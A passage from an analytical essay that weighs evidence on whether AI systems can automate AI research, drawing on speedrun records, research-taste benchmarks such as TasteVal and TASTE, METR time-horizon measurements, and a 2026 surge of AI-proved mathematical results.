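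The number of steps also roughly measures sample efficiency. If each step uses the same amount of text, Fable 5's recipe reaches the target with 17% less text. Closing the roughly hundredfold gap between talkie and a human reader would take about 25 successive savings of that size. People haven't shown that such savings can continue for that long either. The human record is a 21% saving from the same starting point.

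In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of the speedrun, to help judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the outside test results were consistent with the company's own conclusion that the model was still far from substituting for its researchers and engineers.

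People working with agents may get further than agents alone, since all four AI-credited records had a human co-author. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. This shows how much a better model adds to the same person's work on a scored task, but not how either group would have done without AI.

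### Seven public records of progress

If agents are this useful, well-known algorithms should be improving faster. In August 2026, METR checked seven public series for such a speedup, taking January 2026 as the likely turning point.

| Series | Recent progress | Visible contribution from AI |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Steady since September 2025 | Five credited records, a small share of the total speedup |
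| CIFAR-10 speedrun (training an image classifier) | Latest accepted record cut the time by about 23% | Set the latest accepted record |
| Hutter Prize (compressing a fixed piece of Wikipedia) | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi (commercial optimisation software) | About 1.4 times faster over four yearly releases | None credited |
| MIPLIB (solutions to hard optimisation problems) | Active, but not speeding up | None credited |
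| Stockfish (chess program) | About 50 rating points a year | One 0.6% speed improvement |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent (how cost grows with the size of the matrices) | Fell by only 0.0024 since 2010 | None |

None of the seven showed a clear acceleration. But reports of software security flaws rose sharply over the same months, and METR also saw some acceleration in mathematics.

The series differ in how clearly they would show faster progress. METR's data on Stockfish come from testing every new version against the same opponent on the same machine, so a doubling in its rate of improvement would have been hard to miss. Gurobi publishes results only once a year, and the Hutter Prize had no new record. The exercise also ended in early August, before several of the strongest current models came out. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant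 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

The result surprised METR because TTT-Discover had set records so easily, and METR offered several possible explanations. People may be spending less on these problems than on finding security flaws. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing such flaws, while the two NanoGPT contributors METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. Models may also be worse at this work than at finding flaws, or poor data may hide an acceleration.

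Another possibility is that companies keep their best discoveries secret. An AI company that finds a cheaper way to train a model has good reason not to publish it, so the most valuable discoveries would be missing from every public series. Google and OpenAI have both announced efficiency gains that their own AI systems helped find, though presumably not all of them. Anthropic also limits how much Fable 5 will help the public build large language models, which would hold back outside contributors more than its own staff. But secrecy can't explain why Stockfish's progress hasn't sped up, and the companies' own accounts don't point to a huge hidden acceleration. Anthropic said in September that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI.

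Limited spending seems the most useful explanation to test, because someone could test it in a few weeks. If agents with a million-dollar budget still stopped improving a heavily optimised program after a gain of a percent or two, the limit would probably be the kind of ideas they can come up with.

### Data and architecture

The speedrun fixes its source of text, so it doesn't measure gains from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han measured those gains separately from gains due to better training recipes. They took one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor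 of 3.7.

The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 one drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. The experiment didn't test synthetic data, which Patel also credits.

The gains from data and recipes overlapped. Multiplying them would give a saving of about 44-fold, but using the newest of both saved only about 15-fold. The result also depends on the tests used for scoring. A large, varied dataset called the Pile did worse than the Reddit dataset, probably because the tests are ordinary English questions, while the Pile includes patents, computer code and parliamentary debates.

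A larger problem is that the models were tiny. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can train on plenty of mediocre text without much harm. Many improvements to architecture and optimisers mainly keep very large training runs stable, so a small experiment shows almost none of their benefit. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 therefore probably overstates the importance of data for leading models, and it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning behind much of the recent progress.

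Even with those limits, the finding favours the first argument. Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could have found many of these data improvements by trial and error, filtering the text differently, training a small model and checking whether it did better. Each test is easy to score, and choosing what to test takes some judgement but no great insight.

### How much of this needed a deep idea

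Based on these records, most measured progress didn't require exceptional judgment. A persistent system with ordinary judgment could plausibly have found a good share of the gains from better data and, given the same literature to borrow from, most of the speedrun's improvements.

But all of these records were set after the most important choices had been made. The NanoGPT speedrun started with a transformer, and everything its contributors did made a transformer train faster. A similar contest in 2014 would have started with a recurrent network, and most winning entries would have been better ways to train one. Someone would still have had to realize that dropping recurrence was worth the effort.

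Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from a handful of changes whose benefits grow with scale, rather than from a long series of new algorithms. The transformer is one such change. Many of the other changes researchers have tested give a small saving that is about the same at any scale, and a search limited to small experiments would mostly find those.

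Those few changes were not necessarily deep. One of them, in 2022, corrected how developers divided their computing between making a model larger and training it on more text. DeepMind found the correction by training more than 400 models of different sizes and carefully measuring the results. This took no unusual insight, and the obstacle was the cost of the experiments. An automated researcher could do that sort of work today if it had enough computing.

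A capability that is still missing is probably harder to find than a typical past improvement. Thousands of researchers have spent years making easy changes to language models, and if one of those changes had produced continual learning or human sample efficiency, people would already be using it. The speedrun also gained so much from imported techniques because somebody had already published them and shown that they helped. If the literature contains an answer for continual learning, nobody has recognised it yet.

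Some easy steps may still remain. Station's bug sat for months in code that some very good programmers were competing to improve, and far fewer people have searched forgotten papers on how brains learn. In 2016, the same selection argument would have made the transformer seem harder to discover than it was.

DeepMind's learning rule suggests how people and machines might divide the work. People chose which part of learning to leave to the search and how to score the results, and the search designed that part better than they could have. A company could try the same with the rule that determines what a model keeps from each day's work. It would first have to guess that this was the right part to leave to the search, and people made that choice in every search described here.

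## Can AI systems choose the right experiments and sustain long projects?

In all those searches, people decided where the machines should look. Research judgment includes picking a problem worth months of work, deciding which experiments to run on it, and interpreting the results. Mahajan and colleagues' *TastyBench* (2025) compares picking a problem to picking a mountain, and picking experiments to choosing a way up. The best models now choose experiments about as well as experts do, at least on short projects. There is much less evidence that they can pick good problems.

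### Experiments on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments when a separate agent does the coding. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks from scratch, on topics such as selecting training data, pretraining language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful GPU) and sends back a report. The model reads the report and describes another experiment, and this cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed.

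Twenty-four researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford attempted the same tasks under the same limits. They used the same coding agent but could not use AI to choose experiments or interpret results. At least two people tried each task, and the best attempt became the expert standard.

The eight tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they had left out. It asks for 500 million tokens of training text, selected from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score is its average loss across the nine languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving every language an equal share means repeating each Zulu page four or five times. A researcher could test whether that works better than giving Zulu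 a smaller share, or whether to remove cookie notices and menus first. Nobody can test everything in 40 hours, so a good researcher has to pick the most useful questions early.

The compute multiplier is the amount of experimental computing the expert needs to reach a result, divided by the amount another researcher needs to reach the same result. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours. A model that reaches 1 after 20 hours has a multiplier of 40/20, or 2. A weaker model that needs all 40 hours to reach the score the expert had after 10 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. Models far below the experts can't be compared with them directly, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared these models with GPT-4 and converted the result.

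Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's computing. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and Opus 5.5 refused one. Multipliers for the leading models doubled about every 14 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and have doubled about every three months since. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert.

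Having a coding agent do the coding doesn't seem to have distorted the test. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.84 with the agent and 0.80 when it did everything itself. Reasoning effort mattered more. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low effort and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried forcing Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it began writing down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop a run early. This may have made it even more efficient, but the difference could be due to chance.

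### Why efficiency rose faster than the results

Performance, measured by a model's final score after its full 40 hours, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear break in December 2025.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

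The multiplier grew fourfold between o1 and GPT-5.2, and the final score grew about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the final score rose by only about 60%, even though the multiplier grew eightfold.

The most likely explanation is diminishing returns. Suppose an expert scores 0.7 after 5 hours, 0.8 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.7 matches the expert's first 5 hours, so its multiplier is 5/40, or about 0.13. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, which is four times as large, though its score is less than a third higher. Early in a task, a little extra computing raises the score a lot, so the two measures rise together. Later the expert's progress slows, and each small improvement in the score takes the expert many more hours.

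If that is right, the two trends should move closer together when the runs are shorter and the experts are still improving quickly. They did when Jaffe and Sherburn cut the runs short. The multiplier took longer to double, and the final score took less time, 10.5 months at a 5-hour limit.

The three-month doubling can therefore be real but matter less than it seems to. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing, but it was only 14% ahead by the end of its budget. On these tasks, doubling the efficiency of an already good researcher improves results only a little. It might help more on a problem where progress hasn't flattened.

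### Is this only metric optimisation?

TasteVal gives every model a score to improve, so it may measure only how well a model optimises a metric. Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They say TasteVal leaves out picking interesting problems, which is part of their definition of research taste. They also deliberately made the tasks easy to check, with scoring that usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise.

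On four of the tasks, they took the metric away, telling the model that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and withholding the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts still had the metric, so the lower figures understate how well the models compare with them. If Opus 5.5 lost the same share, it would be roughly level with experts who could see their scores.

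The models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and found public data to match. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. So the newer model was already better at devising a measure of progress, which Wu thinks people have to do. But unlike someone working on continual learning, it had an existing score to aim for and a task description that gave a fair idea of what the score would reward.

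Efficiency at a known metric is still useful. The strongest remaining objection was that a near-human system would need too many trials, and a system that gets the same result with half the experimental computing needs fewer trials.

TasteVal provides less evidence on whether models can come up with a new kind of method. A model with web access checked 540 of the models' final submissions against published work. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known components, 20% followed known recipes and 8% changed a component. People evidently don't do their most original work in 40 hours on one GPU, so these results don't prove that models can't invent.

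The models also didn't reliably check whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varies when nothing has changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest models in the speedrun did repeat borderline tests, so they can do this kind of check. A mistaken early conclusion may do little harm in a 40-hour run, but in the three-month project with a shared log, it would affect every session in which a model read it.

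Predicting results is another part of judgment, since an experiment whose outcome you already know isn't worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and the earlier results from the same runs, then asked them to predict each score. Models have covered about half the distance between guessing that nothing will change and the best accuracy that random variation in training allows. Their predictions have improved fairly slowly since GPT-4 Turbo, and at the present rate they would cover 90% of the distance around October 2030. The sudden gain in efficiency therefore probably came more from learning quickly from experiments than from predicting their results.

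### Choosing among proposals

Testing whether AI systems choose good problems requires a judgment of which problems are worth choosing, and this usually comes from experts. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals separately, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher out of five. The models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

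Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, and almost every other model did about as well as a coin toss. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with the first one, scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* asked whether the comparison between people and models was fair, since only the people could discuss their judgments. The reply conceded this difference but argued that giving models more reasoning effort was the better equivalent. Before discussion, the people agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Discussion resolved some simple problems, such as a researcher misreading a proposal, but many disagreements were about whether a technique would work or how much novelty should count. The 77% applies only to the pairs that remained after filtering for confidence and a clear preference.

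Fable 5's 60% is also an average of two very different results. The model was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Models tend to favour whichever proposal answers the question more directly, even when told not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some of the gap between models and researchers therefore comes from a bias that might be easy to correct, though 18 pairs is a tiny sample.

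*TastyBench* judged research by citations instead of opinions. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gathered citations over the next 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared summaries of the papers' main ideas two at a time, and all three were poor at predicting the ranking. Nobody tested people on the same papers, so the result doesn't show that the models were worse than human researchers. Papers also gather citations for reasons other than quality, such as a famous author. The three models are also a year old.

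The most encouraging result for automated judgment comes from management research. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced 120 recent management papers to short pitches, with the methods and results removed. Evaluators guessed which of four journal tiers had published each paper. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and eleven leading models of March 2026 averaged 31.1%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6%, though each pitch received only about three votes.

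Gong and colleagues then trained a few small or older models on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with the tier where its paper had appeared. The best of these, Qwen3-4B, a tiny model by current standards, reached 59.2% accuracy. Training a model of that size took about an hour on a GPU. In the seven other social sciences they tried, the best trained model got between 55% and 85.5% right. Using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about the pitches worked less well than training them directly on the outcomes.

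This suggests that a machine can learn judgment. The individual editors and researchers agreed with one another barely more often than chance, yet a small model could learn a pattern from thousands of their colleagues' decisions. AI companies have similar records, including which experiments their researchers proposed, which ones they ran and how those turned out. A model trained on those records might learn a good deal about which ideas to try first.

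But a journal's decision reflects what a field has rewarded, and the missing capability may well depend on an idea the field has not rewarded so far. Agreement with experts is a weak standard for such ideas. If nine researchers in ten would reject a strange proposal and the tenth is right, a model that sides with the tenth loses a point on a test that scores agreement. TASTE would probably exclude the proposal altogether if the researchers weren't confident about it. In the experiments on prompting ideas, experts' enthusiasm for even ordinary proposals was a poor guide to how the finished projects turned out, so a model that matched the researchers' judgments perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

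METR gave models a task closer to real work: designing new tests of AI systems. Its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can apparently clear the bar without being one METR would use. Designing a test requires deciding what is worth measuring, so these results are better evidence about the missing part of judgment than a contest between proposals is. They suggest that models are getting better at making that decision but are still not good at it.

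### Measuring the length of a task

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how long a task AI can handle. David Rein, one of its developers, explains it in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. METR collects tasks, mostly in software. An easy one is to guess which of several files contains a password. A hard one is to repair a partly scrambled neural network, which takes an engineer about eight hours. People with suitable experience try many of the tasks, and METR uses the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. It estimates the length of the other tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

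METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures. A standard curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 92% of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 23% of tasks that take a 40-hour working week. Its chance of completing a 500-hour project, about three months' work, is 2%.

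The hours measure how long a person would take. They don't show how long the model works, or that it could do whatever a person does in that time.

Horizons have grown extremely fast. The best was about two hours in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, reached about 12. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

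By then the test was running out of hard tasks, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons kept doubling every four months, as METR's original chart showed, the best models of November 2026 would have a horizon of nearly 60 hours, but starting from the two ends of that interval gives anything from 25 hours to more than 300. Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in November to address the shortage, and still found capabilities improving exponentially on work that a program can check.

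The estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than the estimates of their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But the horizons could all be too high, or all too low, by a factor of 2.3 if the errors in the human times are about as large as the differences in speed between people.

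Equal proportional increases in task length also aren't equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. These earlier increases don't show whether going from a week to several months will be easy or hard.

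### From hours to months

A three-month research project differs from a 12-hour task in more than length. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and most are scored automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work and notes that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's tasks, which are easier and more checkable, and real work that OpenAI employees had given its models.

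Feedback also comes much faster in a short task. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments in 40 GPU-hours, or about one result per hour and forty minutes of GPU time. A test of continual learning could take months, and for most of that time a researcher has to decide whether the method is failing or needs more time to work. Judgment matters most during that period, and TasteVal's tasks hardly require this kind of decision.

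Models show some signs of getting better at sustaining work. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs in TasteVal improved during the last ten of their 40 GPU-hours, while 43% of Fable 5.1's did. Some speedrun agents worked usefully for more than a week. These improvements are large, but in both cases the agent could check its score at any time. Nobody seems to have published a test of an AI system on months of research in which the important results arrive late.

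This test would be expensive, and model releases leave little time for it. METR had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 before its release. A project begun on the day a model comes out might still be going when its successor arrives, and the company would have to decide whether to switch models halfway through. Testing models on past projects would be quicker. A company could show a model the log of a real project up to the second month, hide the rest, and ask whether to continue, change direction or stop. It could then compare the answers with what happened. This would work best for projects that continued regardless of how they were going, since nobody knows how an abandoned project would have ended.

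### What people still supply

Research judgment is no longer much of an obstacle when a search has a good way to score results and experiments are quick. The argument that AI systems lack a key capability now depends on how well they can choose a problem, decide what would count as progress, and recognize when to give up on something slow. Models are still weak at the first two in the few tests that exist, though Gong and colleagues' result suggests that part of the weakness comes from a lack of suitable training. There is too little evidence to judge the third.

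People did a lot of this work before TasteVal's models ran any experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took about 30 hours on average to design and build. They had to find a question that was open but not hopeless, choose the data, write the scoring code and close the loopholes. A typical model run then lasted 48 hours. Those 30 hours are worth spending on a well-posed problem because any number of agents can then work on it, but no one has yet managed to write such a task for continual learning.

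## What the wave of mathematical results shows

Mathematics has thousands of ready-made tasks, which continual learning lacks. Mathematicians have stated their open problems exactly, and a computer can check a proposed proof line by line. Experts had failed at many of these problems for decades, which makes them a fair test of the objection. If new results required real novelty or years of accumulated experience, systems without them should have failed too.

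### From counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased Astra model had solved ten major problems. Days later, the mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that nearly all the famous AI results so far were counterexamples. A typical conjecture is that every object of some kind has a certain property, and a counterexample is an object without it. Gowers also doubted that models were better than people at every part of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then have produced "much more of a flood of results".

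In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a smoothly flowing fluid always stays smooth under the standard equations. On 6 October it released 372 more results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so about 9% of the attempts produced a result. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and 27% solved special cases. Only 78 were counterexamples. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that almost all came from one agent and one prompt. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million.

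The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the relevant zeros of a certain function lie on one line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of a generalised version, found with the company's models. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros lie within 1/2 of the line, and an earlier AI proof had reduced that distance only to 3/8.

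Three days later Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about why some calculations are hard, and OpenAI published its own proof the same day. The determinant of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products, half of them with minus signs. The permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. For a 20-by-20 grid, either sum has about 2.4 billion billion terms, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand multiplications. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Anthropic showed that the number of steps needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n grid grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, and OpenAI showed the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3 (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Both bounds eventually outgrow every fixed power of n, which is enough to prove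 the conjecture, but they are still far below the roughly 2^n steps of the best known method.

The next day OpenAI settled the matrix-multiplication exponent, one of the algorithm series in which METR had seen no acceleration that August. Its October release had lowered the best upper bound from about 2.3713 to 2.25, about fifty times as much progress as people had made since 2010, and the November proof showed that the exponent can't be lower than 2.25. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected proving such a lower bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

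METR's assessment of progress in mathematics is out of date for the same reason. *How much has discovery accelerated?* concluded in August that mathematics had probably sped up but that this was hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers per month had doubled between January and July, which could mean more discoveries or just more papers. On five established lists of open problems, METR found only three problems that AI had helped to solve that year, and six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were still open.

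A later count, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), leaves much less doubt. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the pattern Gowers noticed in August didn't last. Of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026, AI systems resolved 88, some of them with people, and people working alone resolved seven, according to djbinder's figures as quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

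Counting mentions means nobody has to judge how important a result is. But it measures fame more than difficulty, and AI companies have good reason to aim at famous problems, so the count can't show what share of all open questions AI could answer. This hardly matters for testing the objection, because famous problems are the ones the most experts have tried and failed to solve.

### A random walk and a strange code

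The ideas behind these results are hard to find in the Riemann proof. It is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), and Alpöge released it as code without a full written paper. A smaller result from earlier in the year is much easier to follow.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, which is about primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as the primes or {6, 10, 15}. The conjecture is that if all the members of a primitive set are large, the sum of 1/(a log a) over every member a can't be much more than 1.

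The proof uses a random walk. At each step, the walk multiplies its current number by a prime or a power of a prime, with probabilities based on a standard function from number theory. Each number it visits divides all the later ones, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set. With the right probabilities, its chance of visiting a large number a is very close to 1/(a log a). The chances for all members of the set add up to at most 1, so the sum of 1/(a log a) over the set can't be much more than 1, which proves the conjecture.

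Random walks and the number-theoretic function were both standard tools. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a closely related conjecture, thought the argument elegant enough for "The Book", Erdős's imaginary collection of perfect proofs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, calls this kind of link between fields a lightning bolt. He says that once experts hear the basic idea, they know how to finish the proof.

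The October results contain similar examples. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The solutions recombine existing ideas, but experts had missed these combinations, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative".

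The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain something newer. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, a standard method gives the best approximate answer that any fast algorithm can, unless P = NP. Proofs in this area usually need a code, which writes a choice as a long string of bits that a checker can test by reading only a few of them. The classic example is the long code, which encodes the second of three options by listing all eight three-bit strings in order and taking the second bit of each, giving 00110011.

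The checker tests a string by comparing two entries whose labels differ by a few random bit flips. Suppose each bit has a 10% chance of flipping. A genuine code word depends on only one bit of the label, so the two entries match 90% of the time. With twenty options, a fake that depends on whether the label contains an odd number of ones matches only about 51% of the time.

OpenAI's proof doesn't use the long code or its known shorter relative. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", according to Aaronson (2026). Moshkovitz also could not read the paper without AI help, and still thinks a proof with a more natural code may exist.

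These proofs are all deduction, which models are supposed to be good at, because each follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Zahavy could point this out, but it wouldn't help the objection much. A new training method is like the strange code in that somebody has to think of it and can then test whether it works, and neither is an axiom.

### Asking the question

In August, Toby Ord made a better objection in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*. Ord treated proof as one more mathematical activity that machines are taking over, after arithmetic and manipulating formulas, but considered asking the right questions and founding new fields more important.

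More mathematical statements would fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by working through the list, but a good mathematician goes almost straight to an important question. Ord points out that if a theorem takes 200 bits to write down, the yes-or-no question it answers already contains 199 of them. This shows how much information a system receives when somebody gives it a conjecture, though not that the question is nearly all of the work, because it measures the length of a statement and not the effort of proving it.

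Creating a new field is even less like what a prover does. Probability theory gave people the concepts to ask about chance, and nothing fundamental stopped the ancient Greeks from inventing it. Ord thinks somebody could have explained curved spaces and fractals to Euclid in an afternoon of drawing in the sand, yet it took two thousand years for anyone to think of them. David Bessis (2026) gives a smaller example from his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy*. One of his best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right, but the preliminaries had drained him so much that he never submitted the paper.

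Ord claims only that there was very little evidence on whether AI can do these things. The later results haven't added much, because people had posed the famous problems years before. Ord also suggests that progress might be slower here because nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions, or therefore a good reward for training models to do it.

Patel and Sanderson used the history of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, to discuss how long such a reward might take. In the eighteenth century, Lagrange suspected that symmetry was the key to whether equations of the fifth degree have a general formula, but didn't solve the problem. About fifty years later, Niels Abel proved that no such formula exists. Évariste Galois then found a deeper explanation in terms of symmetry, but the academy rejected the papers, and Galois died with the theory unfinished. About twenty years later, Joseph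 Liouville recognised that the notes might be valuable, and about twenty years after that, Camille Jordan turned them into something like modern group theory. Physicists used it to predict quarks in the twentieth century.

So a system rewarded for solving open problems would have earned a reward for Abel's proof but not for Lagrange's suspicion. It might not have earned one for Galois's theory either, since Abel had already answered the main question. Sanderson suggests rewarding small concepts that explain a lot, though he doesn't think elegance would be easy to measure.

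Patel answers Ord by pointing out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. AI companies also care more about finding methods that work than concepts that explain them, so they would be happy with the equivalent of Abel's proof.

This is convincing for problems that somebody has already stated well. It is less convincing for ideas that, like Galois's, took years to be recognised. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, in 1986, but most of the field took it seriously only after a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. For much of the time in between, a system rewarded for the best current score would have worked on other methods. The transformer's advantage was clear within days, but nobody knows in advance whether the idea that continual learning needs will show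 its value as quickly.

### Why proofs are easier to search for

Even for well-stated problems, success in mathematics may not carry over to AI research, because the results are checked so differently. The search described earlier found three valuable ideas in 30,000 attempts, but its critic also passed 300 bad ones. If the attempts were proofs in Lean, the checker would reject all 300. A person would only need to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, which is far less work than reading the proof.

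Not all mathematical results are checked exactly yet. Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Terence Tao has warned that proofs may soon arrive faster than people can review and absorb them, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Still, any proof can be checked exactly if someone formalises it, while training experiments have no equivalent check.

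Suppose a new training method is better than the old one by an amount equal to the normal variation between runs. If each method were run once, the worse one would look better about a quarter of the time. With eighteen runs of each, the chance of that would fall to about one in 700. A company can afford eighteen small runs of each method, but not eighteen full-size ones. The result also applies only to runs of the size tested, whereas the bound on the permanent holds for all grids above a certain size.

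Exact checking also makes up for poor memory. In the three-month project with a shared log, one session wrote a misleading note about variant 31 and a later session relied on it. A collection of Lean proofs avoids that problem, because any session can use any entry without knowing how it was proved, and the entry stays true whatever else changes. This may be how a system with frozen weights can complete a proof of 250,000 pages. Experimental conclusions are much less dependable. If each is right 95% of the time, a chain of twenty has a 36% chance of containing no mistakes, and a conclusion that was right for one training recipe may be wrong for the next.

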